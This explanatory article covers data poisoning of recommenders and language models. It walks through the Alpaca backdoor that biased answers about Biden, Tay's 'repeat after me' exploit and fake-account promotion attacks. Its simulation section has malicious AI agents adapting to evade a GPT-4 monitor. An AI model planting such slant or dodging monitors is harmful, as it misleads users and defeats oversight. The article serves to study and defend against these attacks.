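# How small amounts of slanted data bias recommendations and language model answers

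## How data shapes what a system says and recommends

Recommender systems choose the items on a shopping page or in a video feed, and chatbots write answers to questions. Both learn most of their behaviour from data rather than from rules written by programmers, and much of that data comes from the public. People can therefore change what these systems recommend or say by adding slanted data, meaning material that favours one side, group, product or claim, and they often need very little of it. Researchers use the term "data poisoning" for adding or changing data on purpose to get a desired behaviour.

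A chatbot can be biased against one politician and still answer normally on everything else. It might give a sound recipe, a fair summary of a contract and a balanced account of any other politician's career, but give a fluent, relevant and hostile answer about that one politician's health care plan. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) reports that including 52 slanted examples in a training set of 52,000 biased a model against Joe Biden in this way. A general test of answer quality is unlikely to reveal the bias, because hardly any of its questions concern the politician.

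### How a recommender learns

A recommender works from records of what people did. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes records that people leave on purpose, such as ratings and comments, and records they leave in passing, such as clicks, views and purchases. Most of the research concerns collaborative filtering, a family of methods that compare users by their behaviour and need no description of the items. In the simplest version, the system finds that many users rated both X and Y highly, so it recommends Y to the next person who rates X highly. Another version finds the users whose histories most resemble yours and combines their ratings.

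Matrix factorisation is a more compact method. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all of the table is blank, because each user has rated at most a small fraction of the catalogue. The method gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, and it predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a user with the list (0.9, 0.1) and a film with the list (0.8, 0.3), the predicted rating is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Training adjusts all the lists until the predictions are close to the ratings users gave. The system then fills in the blanks and shows each user the items with the highest predicted ratings.

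People can change the numbers that represent a film by submitting ratings, without altering the software. If enough accounts rate an obscure film highly alongside several popular ones, the next round of training moves its list of numbers closer to those of the popular films, and its predicted score rises for real users who like them. A famous film is harder to shift because its numbers are also based on thousands of genuine ratings.

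### How a language model learns, and what it looks up

Language models learn in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, which uses text mostly from the web. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next in a passage. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model continues text much as its sources do. If most sentences about a company in the training text praise it, the model becomes more likely to praise it too. This procedure doesn't distinguish careful articles from advertisements, so developers have to do that beforehand by choosing and filtering the text.

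After pretraining, post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. One common form is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of instructions and good answers. Alpaca, the model that Yan and colleagues tampered with, was made by training a pretrained model named Llama on 52,000 such pairs. This is far less text than pretraining uses, but it comes late and directly affects how the model answers people. That is why a few dozen examples can matter here, though they would probably have little effect in a pretraining set.

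A model's training stops at some date, but a chatbot often has to answer questions about later events or private files. In retrieval, software searches for material related to the user's question and adds a few passages that look relevant to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from the question and the passages. These passages can come from documents, a database or the live web. Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology marks these three outside sources on a diagram of where attackers can reach a company's chatbot.

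How long slant lasts depends on whether it enters through retrieval or training. A slanted page affects answers only while the search step selects it. Slanted training data changes the model's weights, and the change lasts until someone retrains the model. Slant from training also leaves no trace in the input, which is partly why Yan and colleagues consider it harder to detect than an instruction hidden in a retrieved document. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar distinction for online shops, where altering one shopper's browsing history changes what that shopper sees for a session, but false purchase records in the training data can change recommendations for many shoppers over a long period.

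### Where outsiders can add data

The obvious way to manipulate a recommender is through user accounts. An attacker registers fake users and has them rate chosen items, or pays real people a small fee for each false rating. Nguyen and colleagues report that this happens daily on marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay, where sellers promote their own goods and give competitors' goods low ratings.

The public web is the most open route for slanted data to reach language models. Anyone can publish a page without contacting a developer, and developers collect pages in bulk by machine. The same page can enter both a future model's pretraining data and, as soon as a search engine lists it, a current chatbot's answers.

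Fewer people handle post-training data, but some of them work outside the developer. Because good examples are expensive, developers download shared datasets from public collections and hire outside annotators to write or label more. Yan and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit either source, by releasing a poisoned dataset and promoting it until somebody adopts it, or by selling annotation services and inserting poisoned examples. They concede that instruction tuning data is hard to access, which limits the threat. *Poison Training Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, also lists the supply chain as a way to introduce poisoned data, and warns that the resulting flaws may be hard to detect.

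Other models are a less visible source of slanted data. In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). Alpaca, for example, trained on answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Any slant in the teacher's answers goes into the student's training data, and the student's developer may not know it is there.

The developer can also plant the slant. Yan and colleagues note that a company that wanted to steer opinion would prefer to put the slant in the training data. It could instead give its chatbot a hidden instruction with every question, but users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal such instructions, and logs preserve them.

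### Triggers, and slant that nobody aimed at a machine

Slant can appear in everything a system produces or only under a particular condition. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* makes this distinction for generative models, where poisoning may affect only chosen topics, concepts or facts, or may lower performance generally. For recommenders, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) likewise separates attacks that spoil everyone's recommendations, often carried out by a rival platform, from attacks that promote or demote chosen items, typically carried out by a seller. A general slant need not lower quality, however. A chatbot that worked a brand name into every reply might still answer well.

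The narrow kind appears only when the user's input contains a trigger, which can be a word, topic or style. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, describes backdoor poisoning as planting subtle triggers in selected training samples, so that the model gives wrong outputs only when a trigger is present. In much of this work the trigger is an arbitrary mark, such as a rare string of letters, that only the attacker would think to use. A topic trigger reaches many more users, because people interested in the topic bring it up without meaning to set anything off. For this reason, Yan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "backdoor" is a loose name for their method and that "targeted poisoning" would be more exact.

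A trigger also affects whether a tester will find the slant. A tester looking for slant can find it in almost any sample of answers if it appears everywhere, but if it appears only on one topic, the tester has to ask about that topic enough times to tell a pattern from an odd answer.

People write much slanted data without meaning to attack a model. Enthusiasts review the products they love, companies publish flattering pages about themselves, and state media print favourable coverage of their governments to persuade human readers. Developers collect all of this when they gather training data from the web. Training adjusts a model's weights based on the text, regardless of why it was written, so this material has the same effect as identical text planted by an attacker.

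Intent matters more for detection. Wang and colleagues describe poisoning as two nested problems. The platform trains its model to fit all its records, real and fake, and the attacker chooses the fake records so that the trained model serves the attacker's goal. To do this well, the attacker has to guess how the platform trains, often by practising on a stand-in model, while keeping costs down and staying hidden. People who write slanted text for human readers face none of these constraints. They can publish openly and in large amounts, and a filter that looks for fake accounts or forged examples will pass their text because it is genuine.

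### Measuring the skew

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, so 52 examples out of 52,000 make a rate of 0.1%. This share is usually counted in examples for instruction tuning, in documents or tokens for pretraining, and in accounts for recommenders. For instance, 100 fake accounts beside 9,900 real ones make a rate of 1%. Because the units differ, rates from different kinds of system are not directly comparable. According to Vassilev's slides, a poisoning rate as low as about 0.001%, or one part in 100,000, can induce failures.

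Slanted examples can also make up a small share of a dataset but a large share of its examples on one subject. Suppose only 40 of the 51,948 untouched examples mention the politician. The 52 slanted examples are 0.1% of the whole set, but 57% of the 92 examples on the politician.

The usual measure for recommenders is the hit ratio, the share of users whose recommendation list contains a given item. If a platform shows ten items to each of 10,000 real users, and a film is in 20 of those lists, its hit ratio is 0.2%. If an attack puts it in 500 lists, the ratio is 5%. That can be reported as a 25-fold increase or a gain of 4.8 percentage points, and the first sounds much more alarming. The hit ratio also depends on the length of the list, since any item is more likely to appear among fifty than among ten.

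For language models, the corresponding figure is the shift, which is the rate of biased answers after poisoning minus the rate in an otherwise identical clean model. If a poisoned model gives hostile answers to 38 of 200 questions on a topic and the clean model gives them to 12, the rates are 19% and 6%, and the shift is 13 percentage points.

The clean twin is necessary because even an untouched model can be biased. Yan and colleagues asked the untouched Alpaca 200 questions on each of three topics and had ChatGPT rate the tone of the answers. The answers about Biden were 82.5% positive and 0% negative, those about OpenAI were 82% positive and 6% negative, and those about abortion were 35.5% positive and 10% negative. Someone who tested only a suspect model and found that four in five answers about OpenAI were positive might conclude that the bias had been planted, even though the untouched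 model gives just as many. Subtracting the clean model's results should also cancel out much of any bias ChatGPT has on a topic, because ChatGPT rates both models.

Two otherwise identical models need the same starting point, training procedure and amount of data, so the researchers replaced clean examples with poisoned ones instead of adding poisoned examples to the set. They also trained a control model on extra questions about each topic with ordinary, unslanted answers. Its share of positive answers rose from 82% to 86.5% for OpenAI and fell from 82.5% to 78% for Biden. With 200 questions, chance alone can produce changes of that size, so a shift of four or five points in such a test is weak evidence of a real effect.

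Outside the laboratory, investigators usually cannot compare a suspect system with a twin trained without the slanted data. Only the developer could train one, and for a large model that would be expensive. Investigators instead use an earlier version of the system, a competitor's model, or the same questions about a comparable person or country. Each of these comparisons involves differences other than the slanted data.

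### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an early public example of users changing a system's output, though much about how they did so remains unclear. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, with the persona of a young American woman and the promise that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. The company withdrew it within a day, after it had posted a stream of racist and misogynistic messages. One well-documented mechanism is that Tay would repeat whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) traced many of the nastiest of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets to this copying, which requires no learning. Tay produced other tweets without being told to repeat anything. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that Gervais "learned totalitarianism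 from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) presents this as language Tay had internalised from trolls, and PromptRiskDB, an online atlas of attacks on AI systems, also states that users skewed Tay's dataset. The tweet doesn't establish this, because the sentence could equally have come from the public data on which Microsoft trained Tay before the launch. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe a third mechanism, in which Tay could store conversations and search them to rank its possible replies. That would be closer to retrieval than to training, and Neff and Nagy expressly do not try to explain why the bot turned abusive. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not disclose the exact flaw, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry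 for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) pointed out.

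## Fake accounts that push an item into recommendations

Researchers have measured the effect of fake accounts on recommender systems since the early 2000s. A dozen accounts can be enough to push an item into recommendations, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Twelve accounts and an obscure story

A hypothetical news site has 1,000 users, of whom 200 like article A, 100 like article B, and 30 like both. Two users like T, an obscure false story, and neither likes A. The site lists the most similar articles beneath each article. It calculates the similarity of two articles by dividing the number of users who like both by the square root of the product of their total likes. The similarity of A and B is 30 / √(200 × 100), or 0.212, and the similarity of A and T is 0 because nobody likes both.

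Someone now registers twelve accounts and has each of them like A and T. The total for A rises to 212 and the total for T to 14, so the similarities become:

- A and T: 12 / √(212 × 14) = 0.220
- A and B: 30 / √(212 × 100) = 0.206

T now ranks above B in the list beneath A, although A shares 30 real readers with B and none with T. The fake accounts make up only 1.2% of all accounts on the site, but they are 12 of the 14 that like T.

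Obscure items are the easiest to push. The total for T is in the formula's denominator, so each real user who likes T but not A lowers the similarity. If 100 people had liked T at the start instead of two, the twelve fake accounts would have raised the similarity to only 0.078, and the attacker would have needed 35 accounts to pass B instead of eleven.

Yang, Gong and Cai report in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017) that Amazon's published method reduces to the same formula, with views in place of likes. YouTube's method, as its engineers described it in 2010, divided by the product of the totals without taking the square root, which favours obscure items even more strongly. With that formula, a single fake account in the example would put T above B. This gave YouTube a reason to exclude videos with fewer than a set number of views, which Yang and colleagues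 report it did. The threshold doesn't stop the attack, but it means the attacker must also obtain extra views of T.

The twelve accounts get T recommended only to people who read A. To reach the site's other readers, the attacker has to tie T to other articles too, and each tie uses part of the budget.

### Fake visits on live services

Views are easier to fake than likes because many sites don't require an account to view an item. Yang and colleagues studied "people who viewed this also viewed" lists, which depend on co-visits, meaning occasions when one visitor opened both items in the same session. They asked how an attacker should use a limited number of fake co-visits. A link from a busy page would show the target item to more people, but the items already listed there have many co-visits, so displacing one takes more fake co-visits. The researchers wrote this trade-off as an optimisation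 problem and solved it to find the best set of pages, which they call anchors.

On an artificial catalogue of 100,000 items, with a budget of 5,000 fake co-visits, an attacker who knew everything about the system was the most effective. An attacker who could see only the public recommendation lists was still almost a third as effective.

Yang and colleagues also tried the attack on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. For each service they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. To demote an item, the attacker promotes the items ranked just below it until they push it off the list. On YouTube, one computer injected about 2,400 fake co-visits every twelve hours for three weeks. By the end, each promoted video appeared on average in the lists beside more than 200 other videos, which together had more than 600,000 views. Those videos had already collected the views, so the total indicates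 how busy their pages were. Nobody counted how many people then saw or clicked the promoted video.

The attack was less effective on other sites. A promoted restaurant on Yelp appeared in the recommendations for about 20 other restaurants, and a promoted person on LinkedIn appeared in those for about 15 other people. On eBay, which hid its view counts and gave more weight to registered users, a smaller share of attempts succeeded than on YouTube. The researchers did not attack "frequently bought together" lists, because an attacker would have to buy the goods.

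These tests changed what some real visitors saw. Yang and colleagues argue that no other known method could have answered the question, and they say they kept the tests small and reported the attacks to the companies. The results are nine years old. Google had already described a neural network recommender for YouTube in 2016, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their attack would work on it.

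### Fake ratings at 1% and 5% of users

Later researchers mostly worked offline, on copies of real ratings, where they could train the same recommender with and without the fake accounts.

In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018), Fang, Gong and colleagues attacked a recommender that treats ratings as a network of links between users and items. To make recommendations for a user, it simulates a random walk that starts from that user and follows links to an item, then to someone who rated that item, then to another item, and so on. Each step has a 30% chance of jumping back to the start. The system recommends the items the user hasn't rated where the walk spends the most time. A fake account that rates both a well-liked video and the target item lets the walk cross from one to the other.

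Each fake account gave the target the highest rating and rated ten other items, known as filler. In the simplest attack, from 2004, the attacker picks the filler at random. Fang and colleagues instead added the accounts one at a time and calculated which filler items would raise the target's standing most.

Their best-known result comes from a set of Amazon video ratings with 5,073 users. Fake accounts equal to 1% of the real users, about 51 of them, raised the hit ratio of an unpopular item "by around 580 times". The share of users with the item in their top ten rose from 0.01% to 5.76%, or from almost nobody to about 290 people. That is a large effect, but the multiple depends heavily on the tiny starting ratio. The researchers averaged over ten unpopular items, so 0.01% means about five appearances in all. Five more chance appearances before the attack would have halved the multiple without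 changing how many people the attack reached.

Random filler raised the same items to 3.17%, more than half the increase from the optimised attack. For items picked without regard to popularity, the optimised attack raised the ratio from 0.19% to 6.25%, a slightly larger absolute gain than for the earlier items but a smaller relative one, at about 33 times the starting value.

On MovieLens 100K, a public set of film ratings from 943 users, the same share of fake accounts raised unpopular films from 0% to only 0.42%, and accounts filled out with ratings of randomly chosen films had no effect. Fang and colleagues suspect that this is because the MovieLens table is fuller. The average film in MovieLens has about 59 ratings, while the average Amazon video has fewer than five. A fake account that rates an average video is therefore one of five or six raters, so a random walk leaving that video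 has a good chance of passing through the fake account, but the chance is small for a film with 60 raters.

The same fake accounts had very different effects on a matrix factorisation recommender, which the attack was not designed for. On the Amazon data, they raised the hit ratio of randomly chosen items from 0.01% to 41.58%, and random filler raised it about as much, to 41.42%. On MovieLens, the hit ratio rose only from 1.04% to 1.24%. The poisoning rate was 1% in both cases, so that rate alone is a poor predictor of how far an item will rise.

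Recommenders built on neural networks are also vulnerable. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) attacked one that combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. They trained a stand-in for the recommender, used it to predict which other items a fake user who loved the target item would like, and chose the filler from those. Each time they picked an item, they made it less likely to be picked again, so that the target became linked to a wide range of items. On MovieLens 1M, a larger set of film ratings, an attacker who knew only 30% of the ratings did almost as well as one who knew them all, raising randomly chosen films to 0.92% of recommendation lists compared with 0.99%.

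The table gives both teams' results for unpopular items in lists of ten. The graph-based recommender results are from Fang and colleagues, and the neural network results are from Huang and colleagues. The last column is the final hit ratio multiplied by the number of real users.

| Data and recommender | Fake accounts | Hit ratio before | After, optimised attack | After, random filler | Real users reached by the optimised attack |
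|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon video, graph-based | 1% (about 51) | 0.01% | 5.76% | 3.17% | about 292 |
| MovieLens 100K, graph-based | 1% (about 9) | 0% | 0.42% | 0% | about 4 |
| MovieLens 100K, neural network | 5% (about 47) | 0% | 2.06% | 0.25% | about 19 |
| Last.fm music, neural network | 5% (about 35) | 0.03% | 1.61% | 1.18% | about 11 |
| MovieLens 1M, neural network | 5% (about 302) | 0% | 0.60% | 0.24% | about 36 |

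Except on the Amazon data, the attacker needed more fake accounts than the number of real users the item reached. Huang and colleagues correctly report that the item reached about 52.6 times more users on Last.fm, but it took 35 fake accounts to reach eleven people. That ratio would matter to an attacker who pays for each account, though perhaps not to one who can create accounts almost for free.

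### IndirectAD and budgets below 1%

Sceptics have often pointed out that 1% of a large platform's users is a lot of accounts. On a service with ten million users, it would be 100,000. In *IndirectAD*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to push an item into recommendations with 0.1% or 0.05%, which would be 10,000 or 5,000 accounts on the same service.

Their attack promotes the target through another item, which they call the trigger (different from a trigger in a language model). In the paper's example, the target is a hat with a political slogan that most of the intended audience would not want, though they might well want a headband. A headband is easier to push into their recommendations, so the attacker promotes that and has every fake account take the hat too. The recommender learns that the two go together and starts to show the hat to people who like headbands. To find a good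 trigger, the attacker tries one round of the attack on each candidate, using a stand-in model, and keeps the one that responds best.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of attack against three recommenders, using data from Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, the games platform Steam and MovieLens 1M. They measured lists of 20, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for lists of ten. In a group of book buyers with similar tastes, a target book that had been in none of the group's lists appeared in 0.76% to 1.14% of them after an attack with a budget of 0.1%, depending on the recommender, and in 0.10% to 0.48% with a budget of 0.05%. An earlier attack with the same budgets got the book into 0.10% of lists in one case and into none in the other five. On MovieLens, the target film was already in 5.4% to 6.4% of lists, and the 0.1% attack raised this only to between 6.2% and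 6.7%.

Wang and colleagues concede that a hit ratio of around 1% may look modest. It may also come from very few people. Every figure in the main book results is a whole multiple of 0.0952%, which is what a test group of about 1,050 users would produce. If the group was that size, the eightfold advantage the paper reports over the earlier attack was a difference between eight users and one. When the buyers were picked at random instead of by taste, the ratios at 0.05% fell to between 0.01% and 0.33%.

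The attack is still efficient for its size. In the random groups, which contained a third of all users, the attack at 0.1% gained roughly one to one and a half real users per fake account, better than most of the results at 5%. But the paper's premise that earlier attacks need at least 1% to have a noticeable effect is too strong, since Fang and colleagues had already got unpopular Amazon videos into 2.85% of recommendation lists with fake accounts equal to 0.5% of users.

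### Finding the fake accounts

A platform that can identify the fake accounts can remove them before training. Fang and colleagues tested a detector that uses only ratings. It measures how far each account's ratings are from the items' averages, giving more weight to items with few ratings, and how much the account's highest ratings differ from its others. They trained it on 150 real accounts and 150 fake accounts from the same attack it was meant to detect.

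At the 1% budget on the Amazon data, the detector missed 22% of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the real ones. Because real accounts are so numerous, it would flag about 370 real people while catching about 40 of the 51 fake accounts, so nine out of ten accounts it removed would be genuine. Fang and colleagues suggest showing such people generally popular items instead of personal recommendations. Filtering reduced the hit ratio for randomly chosen items under attack from 6.25% to 1.97%, still well above the filtered system's 0.08% without an attack.

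Huang and colleagues used a two-stage detector that first flags suspicious accounts, then looks for items that an unusual number of those accounts gave the top rating. On MovieLens 100K, it caught at least 94% of the profiles from three older attacks. It missed between 23% and 38% of the profiles from their own attack and wrongly flagged about 13% of real users. With the detector running, the older attacks had almost no effect at the 5% budget, but the new one still raised randomly chosen films from 0.25% to 0.67% of lists, compared with 1.51% without the detector.

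The second stage relies on every fake account giving the target a top rating. Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid this, though the attack is then weaker. When they no longer required the fake accounts to rate the target, the older attacks stopped working, but their own still brought the target to 0.64%.

Newer attacks generate whole profiles with diffusion models, which are also used to produce synthetic images. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step until something realistic remains. In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the target item and the tastes of a real user who had chosen it to guide each profile. They also penalized profiles for resembling one another too closely, because profiles from an earlier diffusion attack had clustered around the target, which made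 them detectable as a group. Across three datasets and five recommenders, with fake accounts making up around 1% of users, they report stronger promotion and lower detection rates than earlier attacks. This undermines detectors that search for accounts with the same odd habits, because the fake accounts no longer share such habits.

Fake accounts can evade a detector and still differ measurably from real ones. The IndirectAD paper tested a detector that starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads suspicion to connected accounts and items. Its best AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one, was 0.22. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack is hard to detect. But random guessing would score 0.5, and reversing the detector's ranking would raise its AUC to 0.78. The detector was picking up a difference between fake and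 real accounts, but it tended to rate the fake ones as less suspicious. A platform would need some known fakes to discover that the ranking should be reversed.

All of these detectors also used less data than a platform has. Fang et al. and Huang et al. note that they had no access to IP addresses, registration details or social connections, which other researchers have used to find groups of fake accounts. Such data could expose a fake account whose ratings look ordinary, for example because it was registered on the same afternoon as 50 others.

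Other defences make the attack harder without identifying anyone. Yang and colleagues suggest watching for obscure items that suddenly gain co-visits, giving less weight to visitors who are not logged in, and limiting how much one account can add to any pair of items. They also simulated showing view counts as ranges instead of exact numbers. Ranges 2,000 views wide reduced the effect of the attack by about 40%, because the attacker could no longer tell how many fake visits each page needed.

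### A limit that no fake profile can evade

A detector can fail when an attacker changes the profiles, so some researchers have looked for guarantees that hold whatever the profiles contain. Huang and colleagues noted in 2021 that such guarantees existed for classifiers, which give a single label, and left extending them to recommenders, which give a list, to future work. Jia, Liu and colleagues did this in *PORE* (2023), a framework that can be applied to any existing recommender.

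PORE draws many random samples of users, trains a separate recommender on each, and combines the recommenders' votes to decide what to show. A small sample often contains no fake accounts, so they can't affect that recommender's votes. For example, if 10 of 1,000 accounts are fake and each sample has 50 accounts, about 60% of the samples will contain none. An item with a large enough lead in votes will stay recommended even if fake accounts change the votes of the other recommenders.

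PORE uses the margins to calculate a number r for each user. At least r of the N items that it would recommend to that user without an attack will stay on the list under any attack with up to a given number of fake accounts, even if their profiles are of a new kind. The guarantee is statistical because the system trains on a finite number of samples.

PORE is designed to resist attacks that make recommendations worse overall, and it offers less protection against someone promoting a single item. If r is eight out of ten, two places are still open, and the attacker needs only one. Only a guarantee of all ten would rule the promotion out, and r falls as the number of fake accounts grows. PORE also takes much more computation, since the platform has to train many recommenders instead of one. Training each recommender on a smaller sample of users strengthens the guarantee but makes its suggestions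 worse. A platform with a huge catalogue and constant new material would give up a lot for protection against an attack it may not face.

### From products to false stories

Nearly everything above concerns films, music, books and household goods. The similarity formula would work the same way for a false news story, and Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker could sway opinions by manipulating a news recommender. They did not test one, however, and the results for products may not apply to news. Yang and colleagues waited 24 to 48 hours for their fake visits to affect the lists on YouTube and other sites. That delay hardly matters for a household product, but interest in a news story could fade before then. On the other hand, every new story starts out obscure, and obscure items are the easiest to promote. Even if an attack gets a story recommended, it may not change what readers believe.

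Researchers can't compare a real campaign, such as the one alleged on TikTok before Romania's annulled 2024 election, with an otherwise identical platform that had no campaign, so some have simulated platforms instead. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 200 users, of whom 7% were bots prone to sharing false items and 3% were influencers with many followers. At the start, 10% of the 400 news items were false. The researchers ran the network five times under each of five recommenders, for 600 steps per run. They counted users as infected once they had engaged with a false item, though infected users could later recover.

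Recommending popular items spread the most misinformation, infecting an average of 47.6% of users, while random recommendations infected 40.5%. Matching an item's topic to the user's interests infected 26.3%, and recommending items that the same people had engaged with infected 26.7%. Recommending what similar users had engaged with infected 39.8%, only slightly fewer than random recommendations did. Jakobsen and colleagues think this design grouped gullible users together and passed false items around among them.

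Recommending by popularity did badly partly because the model gave false items a starting engagement score of 1.5 and true ones 1.0, so a recommender that rewards engagement was bound to favour false items early on. The researchers had no published figures for the proportions of bots, influencers and false items, so they chose them from their own impressions. Their result for the item-based design contradicts an earlier study by Pathak and colleagues, which found that both kinds of collaborative filtering recommended more misinformation. The two studies agree that recommending by popularity does badly and matching by topic does well.

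A more serious problem with choosing a recommender on this evidence is that the simulation didn't test attacks that create false links between items. Its bots only posted and shared, so it measured how each design handles ordinary gullibility and spam. A design can do well at that and still be easy to attack deliberately. The item-based design, which came out nearly best, is the same kind of system that twelve accounts manipulated in the example of article A and story T. Topic matching is safer from fake likes because it doesn't use data on who liked what, but a propagandist could write a story to suit the topics that people follow.

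Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, simulated adversaries that adapt. They placed 900 ordinary and 100 malicious AI agents, all running on a small language model, in a simulated social network with its own recommender. The malicious agents worked together to spread false stories or, in another version, to boost dishonest sellers. In some runs a leader gave them tasks, while in others they had no leader but recognised one another's posts and shared what they had learned. The leaderless groups drew more likes, reposts and approving comments from ordinary agents, and made more money for the dishonest sellers. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the leaderless agents' more varied behaviour, since agents that took orders from one leader tended to behave alike.

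The number of accounts mattered even when the researchers held the total number of malicious interactions constant. A single very active account slightly reduced the spread of misinformation, while groups of more than ten increased it substantially. Adding accounts had less effect as the group approached 100. This fits the experiments on ratings, where the attacker's strength also comes from the number of apparently separate people.

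Ren and colleagues then tried three countermeasures. Warning labels on every malicious post, added halfway through, worked best, but that assumes a platform can identify every such post without error. The malicious agents adapted by abandoning the labelled posts and writing many new ones in more careful language. Teaching ordinary agents in advance about common false claims helped less. The third countermeasure had GPT-4 periodically review the agents' behaviour and ban those it judged malicious. Its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.3% as the remaining malicious agents learned to sound like everyone else. Both figures are only slightly better than the 90% a detector would score by never flagging anyone, since 90% of the population was harmless.

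Malicious agents made up a tenth of this network, 100 times the larger of IndirectAD's two budgets. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how an established coordinated group behaves than of how small a group can be and still have an effect.

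## TikTok and Romania's annulled 2024 election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right independent, came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the round twelve days later, after Romanian intelligence alleged that a coordinated campaign had exploited TikTok's recommender to make him famous. Investigators have since documented organised volunteers, paid influencers and tens of thousands of fake accounts. They have not established how much this activity changed TikTok's recommendations, or whether it changed the election result.

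### The annulment and the rerun

Georgescu rose in the polls very late. The Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI) reported in *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) that polls put him below 1% at the start of November, at 6.2% in the middle of the month and at 10.6% three or four days before the vote. It attributed the rise to a coordinated campaign, mainly on TikTok, that intensified two weeks before polling day.

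President Klaus Iohannis declassified this note and several others on December 4, as Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT* (2024) reported. On December 6, two days before the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the first round. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, the judges cited opaque use of digital technology and AI in the campaign, and violations attributed to "state actors". Other Romanian authorities named Russia, which denied involvement.

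Romania held the election again in May 2025, without Georgescu on the ballot. Gladun, Wojtunik and colleagues reported for Reuters that another far-right candidate, George Simion, won 41% in the first round. Simion lost the run-off on May 18 to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest.

### How a campaign can imitate popularity

Much of the campaign ran through Propagator, a Telegram channel that appeared in June 2024. *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), an investigation by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that the channel distributed more than 1,800 photos and videos for supporters to post elsewhere. The channel's moderators told them to add their own titles, text and music so that TikTok would treat each copy as original. The moderators also publicised groups for each of Romania's 41 counties.

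A recommender that receives hundreds of such videos cannot easily detect that they came from one source. Its data show many accounts making videos about the same man, linked by shared hashtags. Supporters also posted his name in comments under videos by rival candidates, celebrities and news outlets. DFRLab argues that this pushed his name into TikTok's search suggestions, and it published a screenshot of one that appeared on the account of a rival, Elena Lasconi.

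When an influencer is secretly paid to praise a candidate, the likes and comments still come from real followers, so a filter for fake accounts doesn't detect the promotion. Some of the Romanian posts never named Georgescu. According to the SRI, they appeared neutral but carried hashtags associated with him. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, livestream gifts. Viewers buy these virtual gifts for the person streaming, so a supporter can use them to pay for promotion.

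Fake likes and comments from automated accounts are the closest match to the fake ratings in laboratory attacks, and an almost unknown candidate resembles the obscure items that are easiest to promote. In December 2024, the Romanian outlet Recorder.ro tested whether fake activity could promote an unknown politician on TikTok itself. DFRLab reports that entrepreneur Levi Elekes invented a politician, used code to get a video about him to a million views in an hour, and generated fake comments and likes until TikTok suggested the invented name in its search bar. The search suggestion is better evidence about recommendations than the views, which are weak evidence because Elekes produced them artificially, whereas TikTok's own software generated the suggestion in response to the fake activity.

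### The accounts, the comments and the money

The most quoted figure is the SRI's count of 25,000 TikTok accounts "associated directly" with Georgescu's campaign. The SRI did not explain how it counted them or how it told fake accounts from those of real supporters. It noted that the accounts shared no IP addresses and took this as a sign of deliberate method, but 25,000 unconnected supporters would also have separate addresses.

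The SRI also reported that 797 of the accounts dated from 2016 and did almost nothing until November 11, 2024. An opinion article, Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), objected that TikTok didn't exist under that name in 2016. But TikTok absorbed an older app, Musical.ly, along with its users' accounts, which weakens the objection. Long-dormant accounts that all become active in the same two weeks are suspicious, though the SRI published no data that would let anyone check its claim.

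The same SRI note includes much smaller figures, which TikTok gave the authorities on November 28. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that put one campaign hashtag on all their videos. Of these, 76, or about 6%, existed only to promote Georgescu, and TikTok linked most of the others to real people who had posted voluntarily. Another 83 accounts paired his name with particular emoji. They left 2,912 comments, almost a quarter of them from Georgescu's official account.

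TikTok (2024) then disclosed several covert networks in public updates between December 6 and January 7. The investigative outlet VSquare reported the follower count of the largest network, drawing on a later TikTok report.

| Accounts | Followers | Who they promoted | When TikTok disclosed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 1,781 | Georgescu | December 6 |
| 12 | 1,704 | Mircea Geoană, an independent | December 6 |
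| 21 | 123 | Nicolae Ciucă and the National Liberal Party | December 17 |
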